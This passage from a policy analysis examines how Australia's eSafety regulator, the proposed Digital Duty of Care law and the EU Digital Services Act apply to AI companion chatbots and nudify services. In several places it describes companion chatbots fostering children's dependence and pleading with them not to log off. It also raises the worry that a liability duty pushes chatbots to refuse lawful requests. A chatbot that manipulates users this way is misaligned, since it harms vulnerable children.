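| Share of models with prompt checks | All | 33%, with no checks on another 22% | 67% for child sexual exploitation, 50% for self-harm and pornography | 56% for child sexual exploitation, none for self-harm or pornography |
| Output checks | All relevant models | All relevant models except one that a partner hosted | Half of models for child sexual exploitation, with conflicting figures for other harms | None |
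| Dedicated safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None, from a total staff of seven | None |
| Later change | Age checks, and no open-ended chat for under-18s | Paid subscription needed to chat in Australia | Promised further age checks | Blocked Australian users |

The partner hosted some of the remaining Chai models, and eSafety did not expect the others to have prompt checks. eSafety's text gives the share of Nomi's models that did not check outputs for self-harm as 17%, but its chart description gives 83%.

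The percentages are less informative than they look. Nomi's are all multiples of a sixth, which would fit a service that runs on six models, so 33% may mean only two models. The percentages also don't show how many conversations each model handles. Nomi's main proprietary model was among those without output checks for pornography, and that gap could matter more than several gaps in rarely used models.

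The staffing figures also need context. Nomi said its employees spent time on safety, although none did so as a dedicated job, and Character.AI has far more users than the others. Still, it is hard to see how a company of seven could promptly review distressing conversations at all hours.

### Did the notices change anything?

eSafety welcomed the companies' changes as positive developments that followed its notices. The timing makes it hard to give the notices all the credit. eSafety's own findings date Chub AI's withdrawal to 1 October 2025, two weeks before the notice, so the notice itself cannot have caused it, although earlier contact with eSafety might have. Before withdrawing, Chub AI had told Australians who searched for some blocked companions to use a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

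Chai confirmed that it had ended free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026, the day before the new codes took effect, so the codes are at least as likely an explanation. A subscription is a poor substitute for an age check because a teenager may have a bank card.

Character.AI made the most substantial change by removing open-ended chat for under-18s. eSafety's questions were probably only part of the pressure, since the company had also faced wrongful death lawsuits over its interactions with young users. Nomi added a hidden instruction for every companion to refuse child sexual exploitation and not to encourage self-harm. The company could easily have made this improvement before launch.

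### How many children use companions?

When eSafety sent the notices, *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that evidence of chatbot use and harm in Australia was limited and that eSafety was relying on anecdotes and a few highly publicised cases.

eSafety has since surveyed a demographically representative sample of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. It found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had ever used a companion, which it estimates to be about 200,000 children. Character.AI had reached 5% of the children, Chai 1%, Chub AI 0.4% and Nomi 0.3%. The last figure represents about six of the children surveyed, far too few to reveal anything about Nomi's effects.

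Among children who had used either kind of AI, 3% said it had suggested that it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body, which would be about 60,000 children nationally. The wording could cover anything from self-injury to staying up all night, and the answers depend on children's memories. More children said that an AI had made them feel something positive (85%) than something negative (47%).

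These results partly answer AEI's point about use but leave the extent of serious harm uncertain. Of the children who had used an assistant or a companion, 54% had done so for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes, such as seeking health advice or talking about their feelings. That is roughly 43% of all children in the age group, about five times the share who had ever used a companion app. Most of these conversations must therefore happen on general assistants such as ChatGPT, which raises a question about eSafety's choice of companies, because the notices covered no general assistants.

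### Fifty products a week before the deadline

In *Exclusive-Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026), published on 2 March, Reuters reported its own rough test of the wider market, covering the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Its reporters asked the chatbots for restricted content and about their moderation policies, read the companies' published terms and contacted them.

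Nine products had introduced or announced age assurance. Another 11 had filters for all users or planned to block Australians altogether, either of which would comply with the codes. The remaining 30 had taken no apparent steps. Three-quarters of the companion chatbots had no filters or age checks in place or planned, and one in six had not published an email address for reporting suspected breaches, which the codes also require.

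The review took place before the deadline, so those 30 products were not yet in breach, and some companies may have made changes that reporters could not see. Counting products also overstates how many people were unprotected, since most of the large assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, had begun to comply, though Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was a prominent exception. Still, a child who wants an unrestricted chatbot needs to find only one of the 30. In response, eSafety threatened action against the app stores and search engines that lead people to such services, which is sensible when a small foreign company may not respond to the regulator.

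An eSafety spokesperson also accused AI companies of using "emotional manipulation" to draw young people into excessive chatbot use. The codes do little about this, because a companion chatbot that pleads with a child not to log off has not generated any of the five restricted kinds of material. eSafety therefore has much the same difficulty as Ofcom in addressing harm that builds up through legal conversation. The Expectations are broad enough for eSafety to ask about such harm, and it did ask in its notices whether services told users how long they had been chatting, but it cannot fine a company for giving a bad answer.

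### Enforcement against nudify services

eSafety has been more forceful with nudify services. On 8 September 2025, eSafety (2025) announced a formal warning to an unnamed UK company for breaching the industry standard. The company's services drew about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and school students had used them to make sexual images of classmates. eSafety found that the company had failed to provide appropriate safeguards and had advertised a "schoolgirl" option.

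The company restricted Australians' access to its three services on 27 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company*. The services later returned under a new owner with age checks.

In May 2026, eSafety took its first enforcement action under the age-restricted codes, giving an Argentina-based nudify provider that had ignored its earlier approaches 14 days to introduce age assurance (eSafety, 2026). That service and two associated ones withdrew from Australia, and another company promised to comply after receiving a direction in June. By then, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, the seven most widely used nudify services in the country had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply.

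eSafety achieved this result quickly, and without going to court for a penalty, against companies that had shown little interest in safety. But withdrawing from one country doesn't change the product's design, and a determined student can use a VPN or find another app. Age checks also don't protect a girl whose photograph an adult uploads. She depends on the industry standard, which requires the service to refuse to make the image no matter who asks for it. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety has since gained the power to order the removal or blocking of such services.

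### What questions revealed that tests could not

The notices to companion chatbot companies revealed practices that outside testers could not have found by talking to the chatbots. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all used their users' conversations to fine-tune their models. If a company fails to filter out a conversation that encourages self-harm, it could influence what the chatbot later tells someone else. Chai relied on an outside partner to host one of its models and run its safeguards, and that partner checked prompts but not outputs. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported child sexual exploitation material to the authorities or to the US clearing house for such reports.

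The companies' answers also showed that some knew little about their own safeguards. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its tools. Nomi had stopped recording error rates for some tools and had never known them for others. Chai could describe its error rates only as "high", "medium" or "low". A tester might find that a filter fails, but would not learn that the company had no way of noticing. Chub AI also said it had made no changes in response to its red-teaming during the period.

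However, companies' own figures can be misleading, because they can make a company that prohibits more and handles complaints properly look worse than one that does neither. In three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography as breaches of its terms. Chub AI had no comparable figure because its terms did not mention pornography.

Tests would have been better at showing whether the safeguards worked. eSafety states that it did not verify the companies' claims through technical tests or independent research, and its findings contain at least one contradiction. It lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users who mentioned self-harm to help, but also reports Chai's claim that a special model gave those users "resources and de-escalation". A few test conversations might have resolved this. Longer ones could have shown whether Character.AI's filters for under-18s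 still worked after several hundred messages, which is closer to how people use companions.

The two methods would work best together, because testers can use companies' answers to decide what to test. After Nomi disclosed that its main model had no output checks for pornography, for example, the obvious next step was to open an account as a 14-year-old and see what the model produced. In a statement marking her ten years in the role, Inman Grant called for regulators to have stronger technical capabilities and powers to examine AI systems independently, arguing that they cannot establish whether safeguards work from companies' policies and assurances (Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*).

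## What does Australia's digital duty of care require?

The Digital Duty of Care Act gives companies one general duty to provide a safe online environment. It replaces the current mix of industry codes and safety rules, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). The hardest question will often be how much a company must spend to reduce harm.

The Australian Government published a draft of the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) for public comment on 8 September 2026. The lower house passed the bill in October with 23 amendments, and the Greens secured further amendments in return for their votes in the Senate. Section numbers also changed. The September draft is therefore a good guide to how the duty works but not to the final wording.

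### Who is responsible, and for which AI services

Under the draft, whoever provides a service and whoever is in a position to control it day to day are both responsible for it. That plainly covers the deployer of a companion app, and it could cover a contractor that runs the app on the deployer's behalf. It is less clear whether the draft covers a developer that only licenses its model to the deployer. The developer can quickly change how the chatbot behaves, but it doesn't set the app's age limits or handle complaints, so a court might well find that it does not control the service.

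The duty covers AI services in more than one way. According to the Australian Government's May issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), many chatbots and image generators already count as "designated internet services", a broad category of websites and apps. The draft covers that whole category, so the duty applies to a standalone AI companion even if it has no sharing feature, which it might need to be covered in the UK. The draft also names services that let people generate material with AI and share it through another online service. A chatbot within a social media or search service is covered as part of that service.

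The draft lets the minister exempt services that pose little risk or that few Australians use. Communications Minister Anika Wells gave a café's and a bookkeeper's websites as examples of low-risk services, Stan reports. The exemption for little-used services is riskier for AI. Only 0.3% of the children in eSafety's survey had used the AI companion Nomi, but a companion with so few users can still do them serious harm.

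### The harms a company must prevent

In the draft, a safe online environment is one that protects people in Australia from a list of harms. The list is longer for children.

| Whom the rule protects | Harms listed in the September draft |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Child sexual abuse and grooming; encouragement of sexual violence, extreme violence, suicide or self-harm; violent threats and serious harassment; support for terrorism; encouragement of crime, illicit drug use or cruelty to animals |
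| Children | Pornography; encouragement of disordered eating; hostility towards women or gender equality; glorification of crime; dangerous stunts; abuse and bullying; anything else that could seriously harm a child; harm from a service's design features |
| Under-16s on social media | Features such as endless feeds and popularity counts, which must not operate for them at all |

A chatbot that coaches a 14-year-old to skip meals would fall under the rule on disordered eating. If the user were 19, that rule would not apply, though the rule on self-harm might. The draft also covers harm to people who have never used the service, so it protects a girl whose classmates upload her photograph to a nudify app. It refers to harmful "conduct" as well as material, which may matter for AI agents that cause harm by acting.

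The rules on design features suit chatbots less well. The draft names recommender systems, endless feeds, popularity counts, disappearing posts, and reserving such features for account holders, all familiar from social media. The list isn't exhaustive, so eSafety could argue that a companion chatbot's memory, or its tendency to send the first message, is also a design feature.

Parliament then added a rule aimed directly at companion chatbots through an amendment from Kate Chaney, a crossbench MP, which the government accepted in October. The amendment put some chatbot behaviour on the list of harms. According to the wording in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Guardian, a chatbot's behaviour is covered only if it both simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence on the chatbot as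 a substitute for relationships with people.

Bot Mutiny points out that the rule is narrower than the ban on emotional intimacy that headlines described. An AI tutor that praises a child warmly would not break it, but a companion chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old her friends will never understand her, and pleads with her when she tries to log off, almost certainly would.

This amendment deals with harm that builds up through friendly, legal messages, which Ofcom and eSafety have both struggled to reach. Many cases will be difficult to judge. Suppose a child talks to a pleasant, well-behaved companion for four hours a day and stops seeing her friends. The word "fosters" does not obviously require intent, so the company might be in breach. But eSafety would have to show that the chatbot contributed to her isolation, rather than attracting a child who was already isolated. It would probably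 need records of conversations over several weeks, and data on how children's use changed when the company added or removed a feature.

### Annual risk assessments

*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies must carry out a written risk assessment every year and identify major design changes that create new harms. Under the September draft, a company lists every reasonably foreseeable risk, the features that create it and the people it could affect, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For each safeguard, it records how effective it expects the safeguard to be, for how long, and on what basis. It must keep the assessment for six years and give it to eSafety within 30 days of a request.

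Having to state a basis could make a large difference for AI companies. Chub AI and Nomi, for example, had few or no error rates to give eSafety in 2025. Under the draft, such companies could not honestly say how effective their filters were without testing them. The draft also lets eSafety specify the benchmarks a company must use, so eSafety could require every companion app to run the same set of test conversations.

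A company needs a further assessment before making any change that "could introduce new or additional risks". This is a lower threshold than the UK's "significant" change. A deployer that rewrites an AI companion's system instructions to make it more affectionate would clearly need a further assessment. The literal wording could cover almost any edit, so eSafety will probably have to explain in guidance which edits require one.

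A company that fails to carry out an assessment breaches the duty even if nobody is harmed. The draft lets eSafety publish guidelines, but it does not treat companies that follow them as having complied. The UK's Act does give that protection to companies that follow Ofcom's codes. Without it, companies are less certain that they have complied, but they also have less reason to do only what a code mentions.

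### What counts as "reasonably practicable"

The draft requires a company to ensure a safe environment only "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it lists factors to weigh in deciding what that means.

| Matter to weigh | How it might apply to a companion app |
|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | How often conversations about food lead to dangerous advice |
| How severe the harm could be | A suicide counts for far more than an upsetting message |
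| What the company knows, or ought to know, about the harm and ways to reduce it | The company cannot plead ignorance of a danger that its own users have reported |
| Whether safeguards are available and suitable | A deployer may be unable to retrain a licensed model but able to switch to a safer one |
| Cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk | A safeguard may be necessary even if it costs more than the harm it prevents |
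| Effect on the privacy that an ordinary person would expect, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk | Letting staff read private conversations counts against a safeguard |

All of these except privacy come from workplace safety law. Section 18 of Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 lists the same matters in the same order and nearly the same words. The idea of gross disproportion goes back at least to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 English case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal required the mine owner to prove the disproportion.

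The Australian list does not include the company's size or wealth, whereas the UK's Act includes size and capacity. The list is open-ended, so a start-up could still argue that it cannot afford a safeguard, but workplace law would give that argument little support.

The section on these matters had been renumbered by November, and its wording may also have changed. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), still discusses privacy and cost as matters that companies must take into account.

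### An invented example

A hypothetical company expects its companion app to cause 100 serious harms a year without safeguards. It is considering four safeguards, in the order shown. All the figures are invented, and the costs are annual. The third column shows how many more harms each safeguard prevents when added to those above it.

| Safeguard | Cost | Further harms prevented | Cost per harm prevented |
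|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | A$0.4 million | 60 | About A$6,700 |
| Age assurance | A$1.5 million | 25 | A$60,000 |
| Retraining the model on filtered data | A$10 million | 8 | A$1.25 million |
| Human review of all chats | A$40 million | 5 | A$8 million |

Suppose preventing one of these harms is worth A$0.5 million. A safeguard passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if its benefits exceed its costs. The filter and the age checks pass easily. Retraining fails because it costs A$10 million and prevents only A$4 million of harm.

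Under the "grossly disproportionate" standard, a company may still have to adopt a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. Retraining costs 2.5 times as much as the harm it prevents, and the company would have to do it if a court found that cost disproportionate but not grossly so. Human review costs 16 times as much, and few courts would require it if cost were the only consideration.

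The statute does not set a multiplier at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. In this example, any multiplier above 2.5 and below 16 gives the same answer. The value assigned to each harm and the way the company counts costs can matter as much as the multiplier. If a few of the 100 harms were deaths, A$0.5 million would be far too low an average. If the retrained model stayed in use for three years, it would prevent 24 harms for the same A$10 million, or about A$417,000 each, and retraining would pass even the ordinary test.

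A company could also distort the result by grouping safeguards. Retraining and human review together prevent 13 harms but cost A$50 million, nearly eight times what preventing those harms is worth, so a company that wanted to avoid retraining might present the two as one proposal. eSafety could instead group safeguards to make them look worthwhile, because the first three together cost only about A$128,000 per harm prevented. The fairest method is to judge each safeguard by what it adds to the others.

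Privacy is a separate reason for the company to reject human review. If the app had 200,000 users, its staff would read the private conversations of 40,000 people for every harm they prevented, and many of those people would have confided things they had told nobody else. That might be grossly disproportionate even if the review cost almost nothing. An output filter also processes every message, but it intrudes much less because no person reads the conversation. Age assurance falls between the two, and how much it intrudes depends on whether the company estimates a user's age from a selfie or keeps a copy of a passport.

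The company would still have to consider less intrusive versions of the safeguard. Staff might review only the 1% of chats that the filter flags as dangerous. If that cost A$0.4 million and prevented three of the five harms, each harm prevented would cost about A$133,000, and it would be hard to call either the expense or the intrusion grossly disproportionate.

The September draft exempts lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults". A chatbot is not an adult, so a company that offers companion chatbots probably couldn't rely on this exemption.

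### Penalties, lawsuits and the start date

The draft set the maximum penalty for breaching the duty at 60,000 penalty units, or A$21.84 million at the A$364 per unit given by Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm. Courts can generally fine a company five times the stated amount, which gives the A$109 million that the government originally proposed. The Greens' deal raised the maximum, which Stan describes as A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue. If the cap is whichever figure is higher, as in the UK, the percentage matters only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion, though a A$109 million fine would ruin most companion apps.

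Wells pointed out that 5% is between Canada's 3% and the EU's 6%, and that European courts tend to award only part of the maximum. The UK's limit is 10%.

Most cases will probably end well short of the maximum penalty. The draft lets eSafety issue a formal warning, which it can publish, or an infringement notice of A$218,400 for a single breach by a company. It can also direct a company to take specified action. This could improve safety more than a fine, because eSafety could order a company to add output checks to the model that most of its users talk to.

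Individuals and groups can also sue a company that breaches its duty, and a separate complaints body will offer them a faster route. For example, the parents of a child with an eating disorder could argue that a companion app should have checked her age. They would presumably have to show that the company's failure contributed to her illness, which is difficult when a disorder has several causes. The company's risk assessment could be their best evidence, particularly if the company rated the danger as high and then rejected a cheap safeguard.

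That possibility may tempt companies to write vague assessments. The draft partly deters this by making it a breach in itself to leave a foreseeable risk out of an assessment.

Johnson and Ambrose (2026), in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, warned that a private right to sue leads to frivolous lawsuits. They were writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The "reasonably practicable" test gives companies some protection, because one dangerous reply doesn't prove a breach if the company took sensible precautions. But a company still has to pay lawyers to show this, and a small one might settle a weak claim instead.

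The draft's main provisions, including the duty, would begin 12 months after royal assent, when the bill becomes law, so companies will probably have until late 2027 to comply. The power to make app stores and search engines remove nudify services within 24 hours would start the day after assent. If the final Act keeps this timetable, the age-restricted codes that began in March 2026 will last less than two years.

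The change could weaken some protections. The current industry standard explicitly requires high-impact generative AI services to detect child sexual abuse material in their training data. Under a general duty, eSafety might have to show that such detection was reasonably practicable for each company. The new duty could also be short-lived, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

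### Does the law threaten free speech?

Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". The US ambassador, David Brat, objected more precisely that vaguely defined harms and very large fines "will push platforms to censor lawful speech". Under the duty, a company risks a fine for leaving up harmful content but no penalty for removing harmless content. By that reasoning, chatbots would refuse more requests. A 16-year-old who asks how to stay safe at a party where people are taking drugs might get a lecture instead of useful information.

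Some of the draft's harms are vague. "Hostile attitudes" towards gender equality could describe a lot of ordinary political argument, and the minister can add harms to the lists. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* objects to this, saying the draft leaves too much power with the minister. The minister must seek eSafety's advice first, and either house of Parliament can normally strike out an addition, but only after it is made.

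Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Parliament in October that the law does not undermine free speech. Smalley reports that he said Australians would be able to "decide themselves" what they see, "rather than someone in the United States deciding". This is a good defence of the new right to turn off algorithmic feeds, but it does not address Brat's worry about what platforms remove. It also has little bearing on chatbots, most of which have no feed.

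The changes to the bill are a better answer. Parliament tightened the definition of content that promotes hatred of women, and Wells said it targets material that pushes violence and harassment at children, not opinions about feminism. By November the bill also had a category of "excluded material", which was missing from the September draft's lists of harms. The Senate committee discusses it under headings that include harm reduction, public interest and religious material. An exclusion for harm reduction should help the 16-year-old at the party if companies trust it enough to relax their filters.

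How companies respond to the duty will depend largely on how eSafety enforces it. eSafety has said that it looks for systemic failures under the current codes, not individual incidents. If it enforces the duty the same way, a company will face little risk of enforcement action over one controversial answer, and so will have less reason to refuse every difficult question.

### Is the duty too heavy, or too narrow?

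Brat also complained that the law would "impose disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies relative to competitors". The US embassy had objected in September to rigid rules on platform design, such as compulsory chronological feeds. The draft's duty does not discriminate by nationality. American companies will bear much of the cost because they run many of the largest services.

The government's main answer to concerns about cost is that riskier services should face heavier requirements. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, the independent review behind the reform recommended scaling requirements to a service's reach and risks. The review also expected a duty of care to bring Australia closer to other countries' laws, which would simplify compliance for international companies. This second argument is only partly convincing,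 because although a company could reuse much of its UK risk assessment, nothing like the rule on children's dependence has yet been tested under a code in the UK or Australia.

The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticised the September draft for covering too little. The draft requires a company to assess all reasonably foreseeable risks, which could conceivably include anything. But it ties the duty to act to a "safe online environment", which it defines in terms of harmful content and conduct. UTS therefore saw little sign that the duty would in practice cover democracy, elections or media freedom, which are central to the EU's Digital Services Act. For example, a popular chatbot that gave thousands of voters the wrong closing time for polling stations could affect an election result without exposing anyone to a listed harm.

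Defending the law in Parliament, Albanese said that the dangers of the digital world, unforeseen in its early days, "can be easily recognized" now that it has matured. That is reasonable for endless feeds, which researchers have studied for years. Companion chatbots are much newer, and a company can be responsible only for what it knew or ought to have known about them at the time.

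## How does the European Commission judge AI features under the Digital Services Act?

The EU's Digital Services Act covers the risks to elections and media freedom that UTS found largely missing from the Australian draft. But only the largest services have to assess those risks. The EU adopted the Act about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the Commission has to fit an AI service into one of the Act's existing categories before it can judge the service's design.

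### Which AI services have the duties

The duties apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with 45 million monthly users or 10% of the EU's population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The Board brings together the Commission and the national regulators. Once the Commission designates a service that has passed the threshold, the company has four months to comply.

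An AI feature inside a designated service is part of the design that the company already has to assess, so it needs no separate designation. The Commission applied this approach in May 2024, when it ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about the generative AI features in its search engine, Bing, citing the risk that false answers and deepfakes could mislead voters. It is taking the same approach in its proceedings over Grok, the chatbot inside X.

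A standalone chatbot must itself qualify as an online platform or a search engine. Under the Act, an online platform stores material from its users and makes it public at their request, which a private chatbot does not do. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. A companion chatbot with no web search and no way to publish anything fits neither definition, so the Commission would struggle to designate it even if 100 million Europeans used it.

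ChatGPT searches the web, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large search engine. Until then, the only very large search engines were Google Search and Bing, according to Gizmodo's *The EU Has Officially Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", which OpenAI did not contest, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. Burges Salmon, a UK law firm, notes in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* that no AI assistant had been designated before, and advises companies with similar products to look at what their service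 does, not what they call it.

The Commission's choice of category also affects liability. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were other people's material. OpenAI could then have claimed a host's immunity from liability.

OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027. Until then, the company can add features without the pre-launch assessment that the Act requires of very large services. It started showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 24 August, a week before the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will have to cover its advertising system in its risk assessment, but by then the system will have been running for months.

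### Do the duties cover ordinary conversation?

The designation names ChatGPT as a whole, but the Commission based it on web search. *The EU's move*, in the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, raises the question of whether the Commission will apply the duties only to the search features. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election, where the Act should cover a request to name the candidates but may not cover a conversation about which of them to vote for.

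Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messaging, which is some precedent for a narrow reading. They also see a case for a broad reading, because companies must assess risks from their service "and its related systems", and ChatGPT's chat function could be such a system. In its announcement, the Commission also mentions powers to investigate related systems.

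The broad reading seems better. ChatGPT automatically searches the web for some questions but not others, so under the narrow reading the duties could start and stop several times within one conversation. Suppose a 14-year-old asks it how little she can safely eat. The Act would apply if ChatGPT searched for the answer but might not if it answered from its training, although the same model would write both replies and the danger to her would be the same. Snapchat's messages are easier to separate from its social network because other people write them.

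However, OpenAI has a lot to gain from the narrow reading, since users are most likely to become dependent on a chatbot during long private conversations. The question may end up in court.

### How Articles 34 and 35 work

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires companies to identify, analyse and assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their service. It lists four groups of risks. The examples here are for a hypothetical video platform, popular with teenagers, that plans to add a companion chatbot.

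| Systemic risks in Article 34 | How the chatbot could create them |
|---|---|
| The spread of illegal content | It makes sexual images of real people, which users then post |
| Harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and children's rights | It uses what a child has confided to choose what to show her |
| Harm to civic discourse, elections or public security | It gives thousands of voters the wrong closing time for polling stations |
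| Gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being | It coaches a 14-year-old to skip meals, or pleads with her not to log off |

The last group is especially useful for judging companion chatbots because, unlike the UK's children's duties, it does not depend on harmful content. The effects also need only be "foreseeable", so the Commission does not have to prove that the chatbot made a particular child ill.

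The platform's work would follow roughly this order.

1. It assesses all four groups of risks when its duties begin and at least once a year after that. It considers how severe and how probable each harm is, and how its algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data affect it.
2. It carries out a separate assessment before it launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. A companion that remembers conversations and sends teenagers the first message would be a strong candidate.
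3. It adopts "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found.
4. It keeps the supporting documents for three years and gives them to regulators on request, as PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, from a marketing news site, explains. It also pays for a yearly independent audit.

Article 35 lists measures companies can take, starting with changes to the design or features of the service, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *Mitigation of risks* shows. Later items include changing the terms of service, improving moderation, testing algorithms, checking ages and labelling deepfakes. These are options, and a company can choose other measures, but its choices must fit the risks it identified.

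The word "effective" in this standard means that a company has to reduce the risk, not just make a sensible effort. The word "proportionate" limits how much the company has to do. The Act's preamble ties proportionality partly to what the company can afford, though a business with 45 million users in the EU will rarely be able to claim that it lacks the money. Companies must also consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. If the video platform's chatbot refused to discuss food at all, it could not help the many teenagers who have ordinary questions about nutrition.

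### TikTok Lite and the pre-launch assessment

The first test of the pre-launch duty was a case about the TikTok Lite app, which did not involve generative AI. TikTok launched the app in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission worried that this would encourage addictive use, especially among children.

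On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the risk assessment that should have preceded the launch, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April it opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards throughout the EU while it investigated, using a power meant for urgent cases in which users could suffer serious harm. TikTok replied that under-18s could not use the rewards and that it limited how much people could earn each day by watching videos. Two days later, TikTok suspended the rewards itself.

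The case ended on 5 August, 105 days after it began. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments legally binding, so it can fine TikTok for breaking them without first proving that the rewards were addictive.

The Commission's action against TikTok's rewards was fast by any regulator's standards, and it removed the hazard completely. But this was an easy case, because the rewards were new, ran in only two countries, and TikTok could drop them without changing its main app. A company that had rebuilt its whole product around a chatbot would resist much more strongly.

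The settlement also had a drawback. The Commission never ruled that TikTok had broken the law, so it did not have to explain what makes an impact "critical" or what a good pre-launch assessment contains. In February 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against the clothing retailer Shein, partly over whether its reward schemes are addictive, according to *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). A companion app that offers free messages to users who return every day would raise a similar concern.

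### What the findings on addictive design show

The Commission has explained its thinking about design much more fully in its 2026 findings against TikTok and Meta. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers the February finding, *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) covers the July findings, and *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) covers the November finding.

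| Date in 2026 | Service | What the Commission objects to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design |
| 24 July | TikTok | Accounts that are not safe enough for minors |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos in the "For You" feed |

All four findings are preliminary. The companies can still inspect the evidence, reply to it or offer commitments before the Commission makes a final decision. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge it by every available means. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, that could be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion of revenue that Stokel-Walker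 reports ByteDance hoped to make in 2025.

In the February case, the Commission began with the features. It reasoned that TikTok could put people into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. It then looked at what TikTok had left out of its risk assessment, such as how long children used the app at night and how often people opened it. Finally, it asked whether TikTok's safeguards worked. It thought users could dismiss the screen-time reminders too easily, and that the parental controls required time and skill from parents.

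The Commission concluded that TikTok had to change "the basic design of its service". It suggested switching off endless scrolling after a while, adding effective breaks, including at night, and altering the recommendations. This is close to the order of preference in the hierarchy of controls. TikTok had relied on measures that worked only if teenagers or parents made an effort, and the Commission wanted it to address the hazard directly.

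The November finding is closer to the problem of companion chatbots because it concerns material that is mostly legal. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more a user watches a certain kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. Hundreds of videos in a row about sadness or body image might do harm even if a single one would not. Loupia (2026) reports in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* that a user who presses TikTok's "Not interested" button below a video on weight loss may still get others like it. If pressing the button changes little, it is unlikely to qualify as an "effective" measure.

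A chatbot can create a rabbit hole too. If it matches the user's tone and remembers earlier conversations, a child who talks about hating her body may find that it returns to the subject every evening. By the Commission's reasoning, the company should know how many children talk to the chatbot late at night, how often they come back because it messaged them first, and whether their conversations get darker over time. A pop-up suggesting a break would not be enough if most children dismissed it.

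The comparison has limits. TikTok chooses from existing videos, so investigators can see and count what it recommended. A chatbot writes something new each time, so investigators would have to read or automatically classify a large number of private messages to show that its conversations follow a harmful pattern. Researchers have also studied feeds for much longer than chatbots. The Commission has not yet made a finding about emotional dependence on a chatbot, so it is uncertain how far its reasoning extends.

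Chapman, who works on technology policy at Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, thinks the Commission has yet to do the hard work of specifying what a safe design looks like and checking that companies have adopted it. He recommends measurable targets for safety tools and independent monitoring. Such targets would also help chatbot companies, because "change the basic design" is too vague for engineers to act on.

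### What the guidelines on minors say about chatbots

Article 28 of the Act requires online platforms that children can use to give those children a high level of privacy, safety and security. It covers platforms well below the 45 million threshold, but not very small companies. The Commission published guidelines on this duty in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark to judge whether a platform complies.

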